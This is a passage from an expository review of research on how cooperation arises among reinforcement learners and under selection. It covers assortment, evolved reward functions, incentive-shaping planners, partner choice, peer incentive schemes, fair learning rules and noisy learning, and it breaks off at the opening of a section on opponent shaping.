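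Consider a large population playing the donation game, in which some players always cooperate and the rest always defect. A cooperator pays c in every round and receives b whenever its partner cooperates. A defector also receives b from a cooperative partner but pays nothing. Let m be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and n the probability that a defector's partner does. The average payoffs per round are then bm − c for a cooperator and bn for a defector, so cooperators do better when

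(m − n)b > c.

The difference m − n is the assortment, α, so the condition becomes αb > c. The table shows an example with b = 2, c = 1 and half the population cooperating.

| Assortment α | Cooperators' partners who cooperate | Defectors' partners who cooperate | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
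| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

With random mixing, α is 0 and defectors lead by c in every round. A longer interval doesn't help cooperators, because the defectors' lead grows to cT over T rounds. In a small population, random mixing is slightly worse for cooperators, because a cooperator can't be its own partner. With 50 players, α is −1/49.

In the past-self game, α is 1 because a player that always makes the same choice faces that same choice from its past self. The condition is then b > c, which holds in every donation game, so the only remaining obstacle is the delay before benefits arrive. If a fraction f of the benefits arrives before the outer loop scores the players, the condition becomes fαb > c. In the past-self game, f is (T − 1)/T, which gives the earlier threshold of T > b/(b − c). A longer interval brings f closer to 1 but does not change α. This also fits the finding by Krueger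 and colleagues that moving agents between copies of the game greatly reduced cooperation, since an agent that moves leaves the benefits of its last action to the agent that replaces it.

The derivation assumes strategies that don't respond to the partner. Tit-for-tat can do well among randomly drawn partners if it meets each one often enough, because it soon stops cooperating with those who defect.

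An outer loop can also score groups instead of individuals. A cooperator adds b − c to its pair's total, whoever its partner is, so selecting players by their pair's total favours cooperation even at α = 0. The drawback is noise, since in a group of five each player's score depends mostly on what the other four do.

### Putting a distant consequence into an immediate reward

PBT spreads cooperative policies, but a per-step learner's updates then make them less cooperative. An outer loop can avoid this conflict by changing the reward that the updates maximise.

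In the past-self game, outer selection could add a bonus to the agent's reward for each act of cooperation and keep the bonus size that leads to the highest total reward in the original game. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by ½, so any bonus above ½ makes a per-step learner cooperate. With a bonus of 1, the updates push towards cooperation as strongly as they previously pushed towards defection. The agent still has γ = 0 and ignores the next step, but its immediate reward now reflects how its action affects that step.

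If learners were matched with random strangers, the same outer loop would remove the bonus, because a learner with it would cooperate and earn c less per round than the others. Changing the reward can therefore make up for a learner's short horizon, but whether selection favours the change depends on whose payoffs the outer loop counts.

The general version of this idea goes back to 2009, when Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put the rewards of a learner in an evolutionary setting. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function for a given learner as

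r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where the maximum runs over a set of candidate reward functions r. For each candidate, the learner spends a lifetime in a randomly drawn environment and tries to maximise r. Its history h then gets a fitness score F(h), such as the amount of food eaten. The learner never maximises F itself. Since the candidates include a reward that simply pays out fitness as it accrues, the best candidate can't have lower expected fitness than that one. This guarantee follows from the definition and doesn't make the best candidate any easier to find.

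Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in a small grid world with two boxes. To eat, a learner had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The learner used Q-learning with γ = 0.99, which gives a reward 10,000 steps away a weight below 10⁻⁴³, so food in the second half of its life could not motivate its behavior in the first half.

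The best reward function for this version gave 0.5 or 0.3 just after a meal, −0.05 for ordinary hunger, and −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half open. Opening a box therefore raised a hungry learner's reward by 0.04, even when the box was empty. Learners with this reward function opened boxes from the start, learned the way to them, and could eat as soon as food appeared. The size of the reward for opening boxes matters, since some other candidates led learners to keep the boxes open even more of the time but eat less.

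Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested short-sightedness more directly in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, using planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, and whenever it eats one, another appears in a different corridor. From the worst position, the bird has to plan eight steps ahead to anticipate a meal. A bird with a shorter horizon often foresees no reward, so it rates every action equally and moves at random.

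Sorg and colleagues added a reward of 1 − 1/n for each action, where n is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same state. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing extra, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. The added reward leads the bird to search systematically until a worm comes within its planning range. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they looked for the best mix of this reward and the reward for eating.

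At depth 0 the extra reward made no difference, because a planner at that depth ignores all rewards and acts at random. At depth 8 and above, the extra reward wasn't needed. In between it helped a great deal, and at some depths the bird did at least as well as one that planned two steps further but was rewarded only for eating. The depth-1 planner, which maximizes its reward at the next step, is the closest counterpart of a per-step learner, and it falls within the range where a better reward can help.

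Game-playing programs usually handle limited depth differently, by estimating the value of the positions where their search stops. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) showed in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that, for many planners, changing the reward can reproduce the effect of any such estimate, but some reward changes have effects that no such estimate can reproduce. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) adapted the reward-changing approach to learn reward bonuses for planners that play Atari games.

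All these experiments involve a single agent, which itself gains from looking further ahead.

### Evolving rewards in Harvest and Cleanup

In Harvest and Cleanup, the distant consequences fall mostly on other players. Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 learners on these games, drawing five at a time for each 1,000-step episode. Players could also fine one another, which subtracted 1 from the reward of the player imposing the fine and 50 from the reward of the player fined. The inner loop used a policy-gradient method with γ = 0.99, so a harvester that strips a patch of apples gives a loss 500 steps later less than 1% of its full weight.

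The outer loop, population-based training (PBT), scored whole episodes, averaged over roughly the last thousand, so it had a much longer horizon than the inner loop. In some conditions it also evolved a reward network, a neural network with two hidden units. This network took in the recent rewards of all five players, with older rewards fading by 2.5% per step, and its output was added to the learner's own reward. It could therefore raise or lower a learner's reward when the others had recently collected many apples.

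The conditions differed in who shared a reward network and in how the five players came together.

| Reward network | Matching | Group's total reward in Cleanup | Group's total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | Same as above | Same as above |
| One per learner | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per learner | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
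| One per group | Random | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

PBT alone failed in both games. In Cleanup, the players collected almost no apples. In Harvest, they collected about 400, which is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible. The outer loop scored complete episodes, so a short evaluation interval can't explain these failures. But it scored learners individually and grouped them at random, so α was close to zero. A learner that cleaned the aquifer mainly provided apples for four other players, who might compete with it in the next round of selection.

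Giving each learner its own reward network didn't solve the problem, because selection on individual returns tended to produce selfish networks. In Harvest, players with individual networks also fined each other more often than players who shared a network. Each fine was 50 points, so they would have lost a good part of their harvest.

Assortative matching ranked learners by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. The measure of cooperation was the number of steps a learner had spent cleaning in Cleanup, and how far its return fell below the group average in Harvest. Cleaning now mostly benefited other cleaners, and individual reward networks became very successful.

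Assortative matching without reward networks did no better than PBT alone, which the condition αb > c by itself would not predict. This is probably because the inner loop still trained every learner to pick apples and leave the cleaning to others. Assortative matching can only group cooperators if there are some, and these updates may have removed them faster than selection could spread them. The reward networks changed the direction of the updates.

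In the last condition, all five players in an episode used the same reward network. The outer loop scored that network on the group's total return but still selected policies on individual returns. Groups formed at random, yet they did as well as groups formed by assortative matching. They also did as well as groups using a reward that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand to penalise inequality.

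This condition both gave all five players the same network and scored networks on the group's return, and the two changes are closely connected. When all five players carry the same network, a network that promotes cooperation is always grouped with copies that also promote it, so α is 1 for that network. The group's total return is then also the total return of the players who carry that network, so scoring the group ranks networks in the same order as averaging the individual scores would. Wang and colleagues didn't test separate networks scored on group returns. Such a test would show whether group scoring is enough when the players don't share a reward.

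The evolved rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no effect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that players only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two units had large effects in opposite directions, perhaps because players also had to respond to others who took too many apples.

The experiment assumes that each learner sees exactly how much reward the others receive. Outside a simulation, learners would have to infer this from behaviour, which may be ambiguous or deceptive. Even giving the networks each player's predicted future rewards instead of its recent ones generally made results worse and less stable, probably because the predictions were poor early in training.

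### A planner that anticipates what learners will learn

Evolution finds useful rewards by trial and error. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) instead proposes an outside planner that works out how a payment will change what the learners do. The planner watches the players and pays or fines each of them after every round to maximise V, the sum of the players' original payoffs.

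The planner's payments don't count towards V, so they can raise it only by changing what the players learn. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead. Player i moves its parameters in the direction that raises its own payoff plus the planner's payments, with learning rate ηᵢ. If Vᵢᵖ is the expected value of the payments to player i, the planner changes its own parameters in proportion to

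Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV,

where ∇ₚ is the gradient with respect to the planner's parameters. The first factor measures how a change in the payments alters player i's next learning step, and the second how that step affects the total payoff. This is close to the term that Foerster and colleagues add to the naive update, except that the planner uses it to raise the total payoff and not its own.

Suppose the planner pays s for each act of cooperation in a single round of the donation game. Raising s by 1 raises each player's incentive to cooperate by 1, and each extra act of cooperation raises the total payoff by b − c. Both effects are positive, so under the rule the planner keeps raising s. Once s exceeds c, the players learn to cooperate.

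Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on pairs of learners in three games. In every game, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3.5 and 2 in Chicken, and 2 and 0 in the Stag Hunt. Each learner's policy was a single probability of cooperating, which started at 25%. The table gives the average chance of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

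| Game | After 4,000 episodes without a planner | After 4,000 episodes with a planner | 4,000 episodes after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Whether cooperation continues after the planner stops intervening depends on the game's original payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the better choice if the other player cooperates more than half the time. Learners that start with a 25% chance of cooperating drift toward defection, but once the planner has raised that chance above 50%, the original payoffs keep them cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so cooperation collapses when the planner stops intervening.

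In Chicken, the intermediate case, defecting against a cooperator gains ½, but cooperating is better against a defector, so at least one player has a reason to return to defection. The results after removal varied widely between runs, and the average of 53.8% may include pairs whose cooperation was still falling.

The planner can stay in place while adjusting the players' rewards very little. At first it rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it switched to penalizing defection, which by then required less total adjustment, and that total fell towards zero as defections became rare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players still needed the prospect of a penalty to keep cooperating.

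These figures come from a planner that could calculate exactly how the players' policies determined their payoffs. When the planner had to estimate this from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma reached only 61%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. A planner that could only move rewards between the players reached 91% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69% in the Stag Hunt, where it could not make mutual cooperation more attractive to both players.

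Each episode had only one round, so the learners had no later rewards to ignore, and the benefit of cooperating reached the other player immediately. The planner succeeded because it counted both players' payoffs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an outside process can correct for selfishness, but it doesn't test whether this planner could correct for a short horizon.

### Learners that choose their partners

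Wang and colleagues relied on a matchmaker to bring cooperators together. Learners that can choose their partners may be able to do this themselves. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues studied how much each learner has to know about the others for this to work. In every round, each of 30 Q-learners picked a partner, who couldn't refuse, and the two played a prisoner's dilemma. Learners chose both their partner and their move based on the last action they knew each of the others had taken.

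If learners knew only what others had done to them, exploitation became the most common outcome. Mutual cooperation rose from below 20% of games to above 40% when both the chooser and the chosen partner learned from the choice, but it rose no further. Once one randomly chosen bystander watched each game, over 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation after about 17,000 episodes. In a population of 50, the rate was about 85%, and adding a second observer raised it above 90% again.

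Partner choice doesn't automatically produce assortment. Unconditional cooperators were the most popular partners, but defectors also sought them out to exploit them, so the number of unconditional cooperators fell slightly early in training. Cooperation took over only when more learners adopted tit-for-tat, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against players whose last known move was a defection. Tit-for-tat was much more effective with observers, because a defector's next partner might already know about its last move. Learners with observers also chose an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 without observers.

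This experiment has no outer loop, and its learners are far from myopic, with γ = 1. The design would not work for learners with γ = 0. Choosing a partner brings no immediate reward, because the payoff comes only when the game is played. The learning target for every choice of partner would therefore be zero, and a learner could never find out whom to choose.

### Incentives between peers

Players can also change one another's rewards directly. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, DRIVE. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own average reward during the current stage of training and sends back the difference. The agent adds this difference to the reward it trains on, and the neighbour subtracts it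 from its own training reward. With several neighbours, only the lowest difference counts, so the most exploited neighbour determines the penalty.

In the donation game, a defector that exploits a steady cooperator earns 2. If the victim averages −1, the defector's reward changes by −3 and the victim's by +3. This swaps their payoffs, so the defector trains on −1 and the victim on 2. Mutual cooperation still brings 1 and mutual defection 0. Cooperating therefore brings 2 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Because this advantage is immediate, even a learner with γ = 0 would respond to it.

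The full swap happens only after the defector has exploited the victim for some time. More generally, the defector ends up with the victim's average reward. If the two have cooperated for 75 rounds and one of them then defects, the victim's average is still about 0.97, so the defector trains on a reward of 0.97 instead of the 1 it would have received for cooperating. A first defection is therefore barely worse than cooperation, and the penalty grows only if the exploitation continues.

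DRIVE's main advantage over earlier methods is that it doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs. In a method called MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, which has to be at least 1 in the donation game with the usual payoffs. If all payoffs became ten times as large, tokens worth 1 would no longer be enough. The differences that DRIVE agents exchange would grow with the payoffs.

Altmann and colleagues compared the methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four players, and a version of Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well in the larger games, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. When they changed the scale of the rewards during training, cooperation declined under MATE in nearly every case. It mostly continued under DRIVE, apart from brief dips when the rewards were near zero. The learners in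 these tests had γ = 0.95 or 0.99, so the prediction for per-step learners remains untested.

DRIVE depends on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could penalise agents that had done nothing wrong, and that if no agents take part, they return to ordinary learning, which may lead to mutual defection.

Selection could undermine the method even if every report were honest. The exchanged amounts change what the agents train on but not what they earn in the game. An agent that sent honest reports but trained on its original payoffs would learn to defect, and would earn 2 from each cooperator it met. If agents were matched at random and scored individually, an outer loop would copy that agent and replace agents that followed the method.

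## How selection changes the learning rule

Selection can favour a less selfish learning rule even when matching is random and learners are scored individually. In a model by McAvoy and colleagues with both conditions, such a rule took over as long as the learners' partners had time to adapt before selection acted. A learner that cooperates even though this lowers its score at first can change what its partner learns, and later benefit from the change.

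### A selfish rule and a fair one

In the model, two players stay paired while both learn. Each has a memory-one strategy for a repeated game that lasts 1,000 rounds on average. At each learning step, one player considers a nearby strategy, in which each probability of cooperating is within 0.1 of its current value, and adopts it if it does better under that player's learning rule.

A selfish learner evaluates strategies by its own payoff over the whole repeated game, assuming its partner's strategy stays the same. It is therefore a naive learner, but it searches at random instead of following the gradient as other naive learners do.

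McAvoy and colleagues call the rival rule fairness-mediated team learning. A player with this rule, or fair learner for short, tries to raise the pair's total payoff and also to shrink the gap between the two payoffs. If the gap is d, the learner pursues the total with probability

ω = exp(−d²/2σ²),

and otherwise it pursues equality. The constant σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates, and is 0.1 in the donation game. With equal payoffs, a fair learner always pursues the total. It does so 61% of the time when the payoffs differ by 0.1, but only 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

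McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs with random starting strategies, b = 2 and c = 1. About 6% of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one player was a fair learner, over 99% of pairs ended up cooperating. If both players began by always defecting, selfish pairs never left mutual defection at any tested value of b/c, while pairs with one fair learner reliably did. Selfish pairs probably also do poorly with learning methods other than random search, since Wolfe and Plotkin cite several other studies in which learning agents often failed to cooperate.

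### How a fair learner gives its partner a reason to cooperate

The mechanism is easiest to see when both players start by always defecting. The table shows a lucky run with reactive strategies, b = 2 and c = 1. Each probability can change by up to 0.2 per step, as in a similar illustration by McAvoy and colleagues.

| Step | Who changes | New p, q | Fair learner's payoff | Selfish partner's payoff | Why the player accepts the change |
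|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Both 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | Fair learner | 0.20, 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | Total rises from 0 to 0.10 |
| 2 | Fair learner | 0.40, 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 | Gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06 |
| 3 | Fair learner | 0.60, 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | Total rises from 0.02 to 0.10 |
| 4 | Fair learner | 0.75, 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.06 | Gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.09 |
| 5 | Selfish partner | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | Own payoff rises from 0.06 to 0.11 |

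At step 1, the fair learner starts to forgive some defections. This lowers its payoff by 0.1, so a selfish learner would have rejected the change. The resulting inequality then leads the fair learner to withdraw most of its generosity.

Meanwhile, p has no effect on either payoff because the partner never cooperates, so p can drift up or down whenever the fair learner accepts a change in q. In this run p happens to rise every time, and by step 4 the fair learner's degree of reciprocity is 0.72, above the threshold of ½. Each extra unit of cooperation now adds 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44 to the selfish partner's payoff, so the partner benefits the next time it tries cooperating.

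The two payoffs are now almost equal, and the fair learner goes back to raising the total. Since its partner sometimes cooperates, a higher p now raises the total too, so p no longer depends on chance. The final strategies in the simulations varied a lot, but in most runs both players always cooperated after mutual cooperation.

Neither aim works alone. McAvoy and colleagues found that a learner that pursued only the total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it. A learner that pursued only equality often settled for equal but low payoffs. Combining equality with the learner's own payoff did little better than selfish learning. This fits the example above, where a player pursuing either equality or its own payoff would have rejected the change at step 1.

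### How long selection has to wait

On the slower timescale, players switch learning rules. McAvoy and colleagues assume a large population in which every player learns with one randomly chosen partner for n steps. Selection then compares the average payoffs that the two rules have reached. If x is the fraction of fair learners and f_F and f_S are the average payoffs of fair and selfish learners, x grows at the rate

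x(1 − x)(f_F − f_S).

Which rule spreads depends on n, the learning horizon. With b = 2 and c = 1, the simulations gave these results:

| Learning steps before selection | Higher payoff with a fair partner | Higher payoff with a selfish partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learner | Selfish learner | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Fair learner | Selfish learner | Each rule resists the other once it is common |
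| More than about 60 | Fair learner | Fair learner | Fair learning takes over |

Selection over a short horizon reflects what a fair learner loses through early generosity but not how its partner responds. After about 20 steps, a fair learner with a fair partner does better than a selfish learner would in its place. After about 60 steps, a fair learner can also gain from a selfish partner, and from then on even a small group of fair learners can spread through a selfish population.

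If learning runs to its end, a fair learner earns about 1 a round with either kind of partner, while selfish learners paired with each other average about 0.06. Selection therefore favors fair learners in a mostly selfish population, where nearly all selfish learners have selfish partners. This is true even though a selfish learner paired with a fair one always earns at least as much as its partner. Once fair learners are common, a rare selfish learner also earns about 1, so selection against it becomes weak and a few selfish learners could survive for a long time.

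The horizon here counts learning steps, so making each game longer would not have the same effect as delaying selection. The selfish learner already takes into account the rounds within each game. Delaying selection gives the fair learner's partner time to learn, and the fair learner benefits because the two stay together. If players changed partners after every learning step, most of that benefit would go to other players, and a long horizon might not help.

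The 60-step figure also depends on how selection scores the learners. McAvoy and colleagues use the payoff reached after n steps. If selection added up payoffs over all n steps, fair learners would need a longer horizon to make up their early losses.

Local interaction could shorten it. McAvoy and colleagues modelled players who interact only with a few neighbours, with successful rules spreading locally. With four neighbours each, the condition for fair learning to invade gains a term equal to 0.4 times the difference between what two fair partners earn and what two selfish partners earn. This term again reflects assortment, here between fair learners. The calculation assumes that payoffs only weakly affect which rules spread.

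### Where fairness brings no advantage

McAvoy and colleagues repeated the comparison in other games, including two that appeared earlier, the Stag Hunt and Chicken (which they call the snowdrift game). They also used the hero game, in which the players do best by choosing different actions, but each would rather be the one who cooperates. The percentages show how often a pair reached roughly the highest total payoff available.

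| Game | Two selfish learners | One fair, one selfish | Rule favoured with a long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | Over 99% | Fair |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 5% | Over 99% | Fair |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worst | 3% | 20% | Fair |
| Stag Hunt, taking turns beats mutual defection | 63% | 90% | Fair |
| Stag Hunt, mutual defection beats taking turns | 38% | 60% | Fair |
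| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best | 25% | 98% | Fair |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | Over 99% | Over 99% | Almost no difference |
| Hero game | Over 99% | Over 99% | Almost no difference |

The hero game shows why fairness can make no difference to selection. Two selfish learners often settle into a pattern where one gets 3 every round and the other gets 2. A fair learner gets the pair to take turns, so that each averages 2.5. The rule's average payoff is 2.5 in both cases, and selection depends only on that average. Selfish learners also reach it sooner, so selection favours them when the horizon is shorter.

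In the snowdrift game where taking turns is best, fairness even lowers payoffs slightly. A few pairs with a fair learner settle into mutual cooperation and earn 3 each, when a selfish pair would average 4.5.

The 20% and 60% figures show a different weakness. If taking turns gives a lower total payoff than mutual defection, one player cooperating alone lowers the total, so a fair learner won't do it. A fair learner can make a pair less likely to fall into mutual defection, but it can't lead the pair out of it.

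The larger limitation is that fair and selfish learning competed only with each other. McAvoy and colleagues tested three variants against a selfish partner but didn't let them compete for a place in the population, so the results don't show that fair learning would resist every other rule. They also tuned σ separately for each game, usually choosing the value that earned the fair learner the most against a selfish one. This gives fair learning an advantage, though they report similar results with σ = 0.25 in all the main examples. A fair learner also has to know how a change would affect its partner's payoff, which a selfish learner can ignore.

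McAvoy and colleagues also looked for signs of fair learning in people. They reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a program without knowing what it was. One version was strongly extortionate and another strongly generous, like two of the opponents that Jung and colleagues gave their language models. Both versions rewarded extra cooperation at the same rate. Against both, people cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three, cooperation had risen to 85.4% against the generous program but only to 33.3% against the extortionate one.

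Selfish learning predicts an equal rise, so the difference is good evidence that the students cared about more than their own payoffs. In another experiment, the difference disappeared when players knew their opponent was a computer, which also suggests a social motive. But neither experiment shows that selection among learning rules produced the motive.

### Rewards that protect cooperators

Selection can also change what the learner finds rewarding without changing the learning procedure, as with the evolved reward networks in Harvest and Cleanup. In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2018) gave each individual four inherited rewards, one for each outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. A positive reward made the individual more likely to repeat its action, and a negative one made it less likely. The individuals responded only to the current round's reward and remembered no earlier moves,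 so they were per-step learners. Their actual payoffs determined how many offspring they had.

Individuals that found only their own cooperation rewarding did badly, and every other type in the mathematical analysis could invade them. The more successful cooperators found mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant. When paired with each other, they could settle into mutual cooperation, but they would learn to defect against a selfish partner. As in the model of McAvoy and colleagues, concern for the partner needed some protection against exploitation.

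In simulations with 150 rounds per lifetime, the population also spent about 15–20% of the time in a state where individuals found only their own defection rewarding. When Dridi and Akçay cut the lifetime to 10 rounds, this selfish type became the most common at every value of b/c. Results with 50 rounds were much the same as with 150.

Both studies find that quick selection favours selfish learners, but for different reasons. McAvoy's fair learners need time to make their partners more cooperative. In Dridi and Akçay's model, selfish partners start exploiting cooperators before the cooperators learn to defect against them.

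Dridi and Akçay also tested rewards that depended directly on both players' payoffs. Above a certain value of b/c, individuals evolved to value their partner's success, but mutual cooperation did not become more common. Mutual defection gave way to outcomes in which only one player cooperated. By then, the most common individuals found all four outcomes rewarding, so they could settle into any of them. Evolved concern for others is therefore not enough to make two learners coordinate on cooperation.

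### Learning as a route to inherited cooperation

In the models so far, every individual learns, and selection changes only how they learn. In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2011), selection determines whether individuals learn at all. Players repeat satisfactory actions, as in the Bush–Mosteller model, but their aspiration levels can change. Each player inherits a starting aspiration level and a learning rate h. After every round, the player's aspiration level moves a fraction h of the way towards the payoff just received.

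Mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 2. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. With h = 0 and an aspiration level between 2 and 4, a player follows win-stay, lose-shift, and two such players cooperate. But selection can't easily move a population from lower aspirations into this range. Among defectors who are satisfied with 2, a rare win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every second round and gets 0 each time, so it averages 1.

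Learning can overcome this barrier with the help of a mistake. The table shows what happens to two defectors with aspiration levels of 2 and h = 0.1, assuming dissatisfied players always switch.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Aspiration levels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates by mistake | Defects | 0, 5 | 1.80, 2.30 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 2, 2 | 1.82, 2.27 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.14, 2.04 |
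| 4 | Defects | Defects | 2, 2 | 2.12, 2.04 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4, 4 | 2.31, 2.23 |

By round 4, mutual defection no longer satisfies either player, so both switch. This happens only if h is below about 0.18. At h = 0.3, player 2's aspiration level would fall back to 1.84 after round 3, so mutual defection would satisfy that player again. The mistake helps because these players' aspirations can change, unlike those of the learners that Izquierdo and colleagues studied.

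Tanabe and Masuda started a population of 500 with h = 0 and aspirations below 0. The learning rate rose first, because learners could cooperate with one another. The inherited aspiration level then rose slowly, because players whose aspirations started closer to 2 needed fewer rounds to begin cooperating. Once this level passed 2, players could cooperate almost from the start without having to learn, and the learning rate briefly fell.

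The average learning rate took about 26,000 generations to reach 0.1, and the average aspiration level took about 376,000 generations to pass 2. The process was less slow than it looks from these numbers, since at most one player changed its inherited traits per generation.

This is close to the Baldwin effect, in which individuals first learn a useful behaviour and selection later makes it innate. In the usual account, learning then declines because it reduces fitness. Without a penalty for learning, the learning rate h in this model wandered after cooperation had evolved. When Tanabe and Masuda subtracted a penalty proportional to h, the learning rate rose and then fell, as the Baldwin effect predicts. This happened in all five runs at each penalty they tried below 15 per unit of h. At a penalty of 10 per unit, a player with h = 0.1 would lose 1 point a round, half the gain from moving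 from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

The evidence is only about five runs per setting, and in one setting a run had not passed the aspiration barrier after 2 million generations. Cooperation also depends on a moderate error rate. Without mistakes, the defectors in the table would never leave mutual defection. At an error rate of 10%, win-stay, lose-shift no longer resists invasion, so cooperation would probably not last.

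### When selection favours defection or noise

Selection can also improve learning in a way that destroys cooperation. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied the evolution of payoff sensitivity, β. From time to time, a player compares its current action with the alternative, assuming that its co-player's action stays the same. If the alternative would pay Δ more, the player switches with probability

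1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

At β = 0 this is a coin toss, and at high β the player almost always picks the better-paying action.

In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so a player with sensitivity β cooperates in a fraction 1/(1 + exp(β)) of rounds. If both players have the same sensitivity, each player's average payoff equals this fraction, which is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 5. But a player with β = 5 earns 0.23 on average in a population where everyone else has β = 2. Greater sensitivity is therefore a form of defection, because it benefits the individual player and makes the group worse off.

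Couto and colleagues found that sensitivity rises without limit in most prisoner's dilemmas. Selection acts on long-run average payoffs here, as in the long-horizon results of McAvoy and colleagues, but it favours more defection. The results differ because the players in Couto and colleagues' study choose single actions, so they can't adopt a strategy that rewards the co-player for cooperating.

Some prisoner's dilemmas are exceptions. Suppose defecting gains 1 more than cooperating against a defector, but only 0.1 more against a cooperator. A co-player with β = 5 would then cooperate 38% of the time against a cooperator, but less than 1% of the time against a defector. A player who occasionally cooperates can therefore get some cooperation in return, so selection may stop at a finite sensitivity in games like this.

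In the snowdrift game, noise can be an advantage because it makes a player harder to exploit. *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives an example in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector earns 1.5 and a lone cooperator earns 0.1. The noisier player, with β = 5, averages 0.86 against an opponent with β = 15, who averages 0.52.

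When the noisier player is the only one cooperating, it switches to defecting 38% of the times it reconsiders, compared with 18% for the more sensitive player in the same position. Once both are defecting, the more sensitive player switches to cooperating 82% of the times it reconsiders, because a lone cooperator earns 0.1 and mutual defectors earn nothing. The noisier player then earns 1.5. In this game, selection settles at a sensitivity of about 5.6.

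In one Stag Hunt, the population instead split into a group that chose almost at random and a group that responded closely to payoffs. Two highly responsive players would mostly have been stuck in mutual defection, but a player who chose almost at random sometimes led its partner into mutual cooperation. The split eventually raised average payoffs.

Couto and colleagues also let players choose between always defecting and tit-for-tat in a repeated game. Depending on how much later rounds counted, sensitivity rose without limit, settled at a finite value or split the population. With the usual payoffs and a weight of 0.9 on later rounds, two tit-for-tat players average 1 a round, while a defector averages only 0.2 against tit-for-tat. Under Couto and colleagues' formula, raising both players' sensitivity from 2 to 5 then increases the share of time when both play tit-for-tat from 61% to 94%.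 If only the first round counts, tit-for-tat amounts to cooperating in a single game, and the same rise in sensitivity nearly eliminates it.

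## Training a learner against others that learn

The fair learners of McAvoy and colleagues gave their partners a reason to cooperate as a side effect of pursuing fairness. An outer loop can train a purely selfish player to do the same deliberately, by scoring it over a period in which the co-player keeps learning, so that the player's score depends on how the co-player learns. This is called opponent shaping, which means choosing actions or updates for their effect on what a co-player will learn.

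### A fixed teacher

In the simplest case, one player learns and the other is a teacher with a fixed rule for rewarding cooperation. Tit-for-tat can be the teacher in the donation game, but it needs moves clearly labelled as cooperation or defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a teacher for games without such labels.

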